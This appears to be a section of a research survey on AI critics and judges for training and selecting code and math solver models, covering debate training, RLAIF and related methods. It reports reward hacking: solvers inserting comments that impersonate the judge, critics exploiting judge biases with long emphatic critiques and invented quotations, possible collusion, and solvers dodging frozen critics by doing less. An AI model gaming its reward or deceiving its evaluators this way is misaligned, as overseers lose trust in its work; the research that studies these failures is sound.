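The researchers then had the critic choose one of eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. They counted only the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, since the choice makes no difference on the rest. The critic picked a correct attempt on 73.8% of these tasks, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Across all 500 tasks, that is a gain of about 5 percentage points.

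Much of the gain may come from the critic telling the two models apart. When it chose among four attempts by the same model, it beat a random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. A developer who uses a single solver should probably expect a gain closer to those figures.

The critic can also reduce the number of attempts needed. The solver makes one attempt at a time, and the developer keeps the first one that the critic scores above 0.5. This took 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight, and Wang and colleagues report a gain of 17.7 points over a random choice. That gain is hard to interpret, because the benchmark-trained critic also gained 12.9 points this way, although it did worse than random when it picked the best of eight.

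### Why more attempts can make the result worse

More attempts raise the chance that at least one is correct, but also the chance that one contains a flaw the critic mistakes for excellent work. If the critic always picks the highest-scoring attempt, one such attempt is enough to make it choose wrongly.

Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and a 5% chance of being a "decoy", a flawed attempt that the critic scores above everything else. The other 45% are ordinary failures, which the critic always ranks below correct work. The critic picks a correct attempt only if there are no decoys and at least one attempt is correct. With n independent attempts, the probability is

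P(correct choice) = 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 16 | 44% |

With 16 attempts, the developer would do better to take the first one without consulting the critic, even though the critic misjudges only one attempt in twenty.

One critic in Wang and colleagues' study, trained only on code survival and not on the 24 features, showed a similar pattern. It chose correctly on 65.3% of tasks when given two attempts, 68.7% with four and 63.6% with eight. The drop from four to eight attempts is seven or eight tasks, so chance may explain some of it. The critic that was also trained on the features kept improving up to eight attempts.

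The more widely a system searches, the more likely it is to find and choose flawed work that the critic wrongly approves. *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* (2025), from the cloud company Nebius, discusses this problem. The researchers tried to reduce it by training a critic to reason before answering and penalising it more for approving flawed work than for rejecting correct work.

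The stricter critic made fewer false approvals, but it was not clearly better at choosing among ten attempts on a set of 50 tasks. On some tasks it scored every attempt zero, including a correct one that a more lenient critic recognised. On others, the lenient critic gave high scores to many flawed attempts. Nebius examined the remaining errors and found that the solver had often tested its fix successfully but made it too narrow or missed something important elsewhere in the project. The record didn't contain the information the critic needed, so the researchers concluded that further progress might require running the code.

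## Training the solver on the critic's verdict

Training on a critic's verdict changes the solver's parameters, whereas using the critic to choose among several attempts leaves the solver unchanged. The solver attempts thousands of tasks, and a judge reads each attempt along with the critic's report. The verdict, expressed as a number, is the solver's reward, and a training program adjusts the solver's parameters to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. When a model supplies the number, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It can reward qualities that tests don't measure, such as whether code is easy to maintain.

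### Why training finds the judge's mistakes

Let p be the share of the solver's patches that are correct, A the share of correct patches the judge accepts, and F the share of flawed patches it accepts. If an accepted patch earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the solver's average reward is

R = pA + (1 − p)F

The solver can raise R by writing more correct patches, which raises p, or by making flawed patches look better, which raises F. The training program can't distinguish the two. Suppose p is 0.6, A is 0.9 and F is 0.2, so R is 0.62. Raising p to 0.7 would add 0.07 to R. If a confident sentence in the explanation raised F to 0.6 instead, that would add 0.16, and the solver would probably learn to write such a sentence more easily than it would learn to write more correct patches.

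The trick also weakens the incentive to do good work. On average, a correct patch earns A − F more reward than a flawed one, and this difference, Youden's J, has dropped from 0.7 to 0.3. A critic helps with training if it keeps F low as the solver gets more persuasive.

Elasky and colleagues consider accepting flawed work a more serious training error than rejecting correct work, because the first teaches the solver that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. This is reasonable if the wrong rejections follow no pattern. But if a judge always rejected patches that edit a shared function, the solver would learn to avoid such edits even when the task needed them.

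### What the critic earns

Let v be the judge's verdict on the patch, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The solver earns v. In a zero-sum game, the critic earns 1 − v. The rewards add up to 1 rather than 0, but this doesn't change the best strategy for either agent. Alternatively, the critic could earn v when it approves the patch and 1 − v when it objects. Both agents then earn 1 when the patch is correct and the critic approves it, provided the judge is also right.

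| Critic's report | Verdict | Zero-sum: solver, critic | Both can win: solver, critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Accept | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Objects | Accept | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Approves | Reject | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Objects | Reject | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

A zero-sum critic gains nothing by approving a good patch, so it will learn to object to everything, and the judge can learn only from the content of its objections. The second game gives the critic a reason to approve good patches, but it rewards the critic for predicting the judge's decision, even when the judge is wrong. A critic that approves a flawed patch still receives a reward of 1 if the judge accepts the patch. Elasky and colleagues ran debates similar to the second game but did not train any models on the results.

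### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) describes training models on the zero-sum game. The tasks were competition-style mathematics questions rather than software tasks, and each had one final answer that a program could check.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the solver and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. The judge could solve about two thirds of the questions by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the setup imitates an older model supervising a newer one.

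A round of training went as follows:

1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution for the others to read.
2. The critic reads the question and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver earns r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
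5. The training program updates the shared model for both roles.

The baseline had no critic, so the judge read only the solution. A third version used the answer key instead of the judge's votes. In the other two versions, the researchers used the key only to measure accuracy.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on held-out questions peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

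With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between the judge and the answer key ((74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45), a gain of only about 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training in time.

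The comparison pools three runs without a critic, four with one, and one on the answer key. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that training with the critic reaches the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

They also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

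MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN correct ones. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores about 0. The score fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one. Two other remedies, asking the judge to compare two solutions and making the solver write in numbered steps, did worse than the baseline.

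Training the solver on the answer key raised its reward much more on the training questions than on new ones, but the gap was far smaller when the judge set the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few tasks that the solver can cheat on could affect its behaviour on many others.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Early in training, it sometimes revealed this instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." But training with the reward overcame the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. The researchers call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to correct.

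### How the critic exploited the judge

In early runs, critiques had no length limit. The judge favoured long critiques, so the critic's grew longer until it was winning on almost every question, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward if it went over. They think this kind of training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

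The limit didn't make the critic honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post, which shares the title *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* with the paper, describes critiques full of bold type and capital letters in which the critic demanded rejection because of some catastrophic flaw. The critic did point out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end, because it got no reward for conceding.

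Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic has done its job if that answer improves. But developers couldn't give this critic's reports to a person deciding whether to accept a patch. The word limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. And the method assumes that both agents are trying to win, because a solver and critic that colluded could easily fool the judge.

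### What a console would change

Kenton and colleagues told their critic that it had no tools and could not run code. The judge saw only text, so the critic could pass off an unsupported claim as evidence. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution. On a software task with a console, the critic could be required to give a command that shows the fault. The judge could then run the command, and its output wouldn't depend on how emphatically the critic wrote.

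Software may also be easier to criticise than these mathematics problems. The judge had to rule only on the final answer, which could be right even if a step in the reasoning was wrong. One failing input shows that a patch is wrong, if the task covers that input.

A console might also help the critic learn. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key. The critic learned to tell correct answers from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or rarely changed. A command that the judge can rerun may be more persuasive than an argument, but this experiment did not test that.

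However, a console gives both agents more to exploit. For example, the solver could tamper with the tests, and the critic could write a test for something the task never required. Training would also be slower, since the agents would have to run programs on every attempt.

### Arcadia's experiments with deeper debates

The research group Arcadia Alignment included programming problems in its 2026 experiments, but its critics couldn't run code either. The group used best-of-n selection to approximate training with less compute. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

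Write J(a, c) for that probability when the judge sees solution a and critique c. The critic wants critiques that make it low, and the solver wants solutions that keep it high anyway. With unlimited optimisation on both sides, they would reach

max over a of [min over c of J(a, c)]

The researchers could apply less pressure by drawing n solutions at random, with replacement, and keeping the one the judge ranks highest. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, this method selects the k-th with probability (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 solutions and 10 draws, it selects the judge's top-ranked solution 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick.

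On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic stopped this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Giving the solver a similar amount of extra thinking did not help as much. Rebuttals also helped on visual puzzles, but they lowered accuracy on formal proofs, where extra thinking worked better than debate.

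Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed verdicts, but they used answers as the solver wrote them. Arcadia chose answers that appealed to the judge, so its judge faced more persuasive errors and had more to gain from a further round. The judge's strength also matters. In the DeepMind study, a rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. When the researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to under fifty words, adding a rebuttal raised its accuracy almost to that of the normal judge without one.

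Optimising the critic as well as the solver added almost nothing in Arcadia's tests. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques gave about the same solver accuracy as using an ordinary one. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit. According to a follow-up analysis posted below the study, extra critiques helped mainly because the judge's scores could be averaged over them, not because the most damaging ones were better.

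One programming problem shows how much the critics were limited by being unable to run code. The task is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M joined at the centre. The solver submitted the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which matched the sample case. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and found no error. In a stronger one, the critic calculated 4, and the judge's confidence in the solution dropped to zero.

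The correct average is 5 (one step to reach the first end, then four to reach the other). The stronger critique correctly rejected the formula, but its own calculation was also wrong, and the judge accepted it. A short simulation would have shown all three that the answer was about 5.

### Paying the critic only for confirmed faults

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the critic's reward depend on an external check. The critic names one probable flaw in the solver's work, such as an input that a program will handle incorrectly, and a validator tests the claim. If the claim holds up, the critic earns 1 and the solver 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic therefore earns nothing just for writing a longer or more strongly worded critique.

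A program is correct only if it meets every requirement. Let R(c) be 1 if the program meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. The program is correct if the minimum of R(c) over all requirements is 1. There may be too many requirements to test them all, so the critic tries to guess one where R(c) is 0.

The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter coding models. The table shows their average scores on several sets of short programming tasks:

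| Training method | Qwen2.5-Coder Base | Qwen2.5-Coder Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Fixed reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Dataset's own tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC beats ordinary testing by less than one point, but it trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000 and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

The method depends on an accurate validator. In a separate experiment on writing biographies, training on random verdicts left the model less accurate than the untrained one. A validator for repository tasks would also need information about the correct behaviour, for instance that Django should flag `isnull=1`.

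### Updating the critic along with the solver

Wu and colleagues also tried freezing the critic while the solver continued to learn. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests had become small variations on earlier ones, and the solver learned to avoid them by simplifying its output instead of fixing bugs. The finished solver scored 92.1% on the HumanEval programming benchmark with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the updated one, a difference of only about two problems out of 164.

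A solver can get around a frozen critic by doing less. In the biography experiment, the model trained with a frozen critic made fewer errors but also included fewer correct facts, about 18 per biography compared with 22 when the critic was updated. A coding agent might similarly learn to attempt less of the task.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, explain why a fixed critic becomes less useful as the solver improves. Early in training, the solver makes crude mistakes that general hints can fix. Later its mistakes are subtler, and advice suited to the old ones becomes redundant or misleading. Their system, ECHO, therefore updates the critic and solver together, and it rewards the critic for improving the solver's work rather than for winning an argument.

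In ECHO, the solver makes an attempt and an external reward model gives it a score, s₀. The critic sees the attempt and its score, and writes eight critiques. The solver then tries again with each critique, and each new attempt receives a score, s₁. The critic's reward for a critique is

r = ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)]

where η is a small constant, set to 0.1. The formula gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. If the second attempt is worse than the first, the reward is negative.

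Li and colleagues tested ECHO on online shopping, household tasks, simulated science experiments and web-style research, but not on software. The average scores across the four are:

| Solver | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1 | 73.0 | 79.0 |

Using a frozen critic was slightly worse on average than using no critic, mostly because of large losses on the science tasks. Kenton and colleagues similarly found in preliminary tests that a frozen critic did no better than their baseline.

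Arcadia's finding that a fixed critic was enough seems to contradict this, but it is weak evidence that a fixed critic would stay adequate throughout a long training run. Arcadia used best-of-n selection, which only picks among answers the solver can already write. The solver never learns from one question what will get past the critic on the next, so the critic does not become outdated. Arcadia acknowledges this limit.

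A different weakness of ECHO is that the solver and the critic both learn from the same reward model. If that model gives high scores to a superficial feature, the critic will learn to recommend it and the solver will learn to supply it. Updating the solver and critic together doesn't correct this error. The critic also sees the score before it writes. In a software experiment, that score could reveal whether the patch had passed the hidden tests.

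### Why OpenAI separates the two kinds of reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the model used to check code during training should be different from the reviewer that developers use. In training, they want to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept some false alarms. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the user wanted. The deployed reviewer, which OpenAI tuned to avoid false alarms, often has only an incomplete description of the task.

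The DeepMind results suggest that a training check can be too sensitive. The critic that won almost every question was extremely sensitive, and the solver got worse because correct work no longer earned much more reward than wrong work. In the earlier formula, a check can still work if it rejects some correct patches, but not if it rejects so many that A falls close to F.

Training the solver with the same reviewer that checks its work after deployment can also make that reviewer less useful. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a solver trained to get its reviewer's approval may start writing overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates users. The solver may also learn which flaws the reviewer tends to miss, so a clean review would be weaker evidence that the code is correct. OpenAI treats its deployed reviewer as a separate training task and monitors how well it grades code written by Codex.
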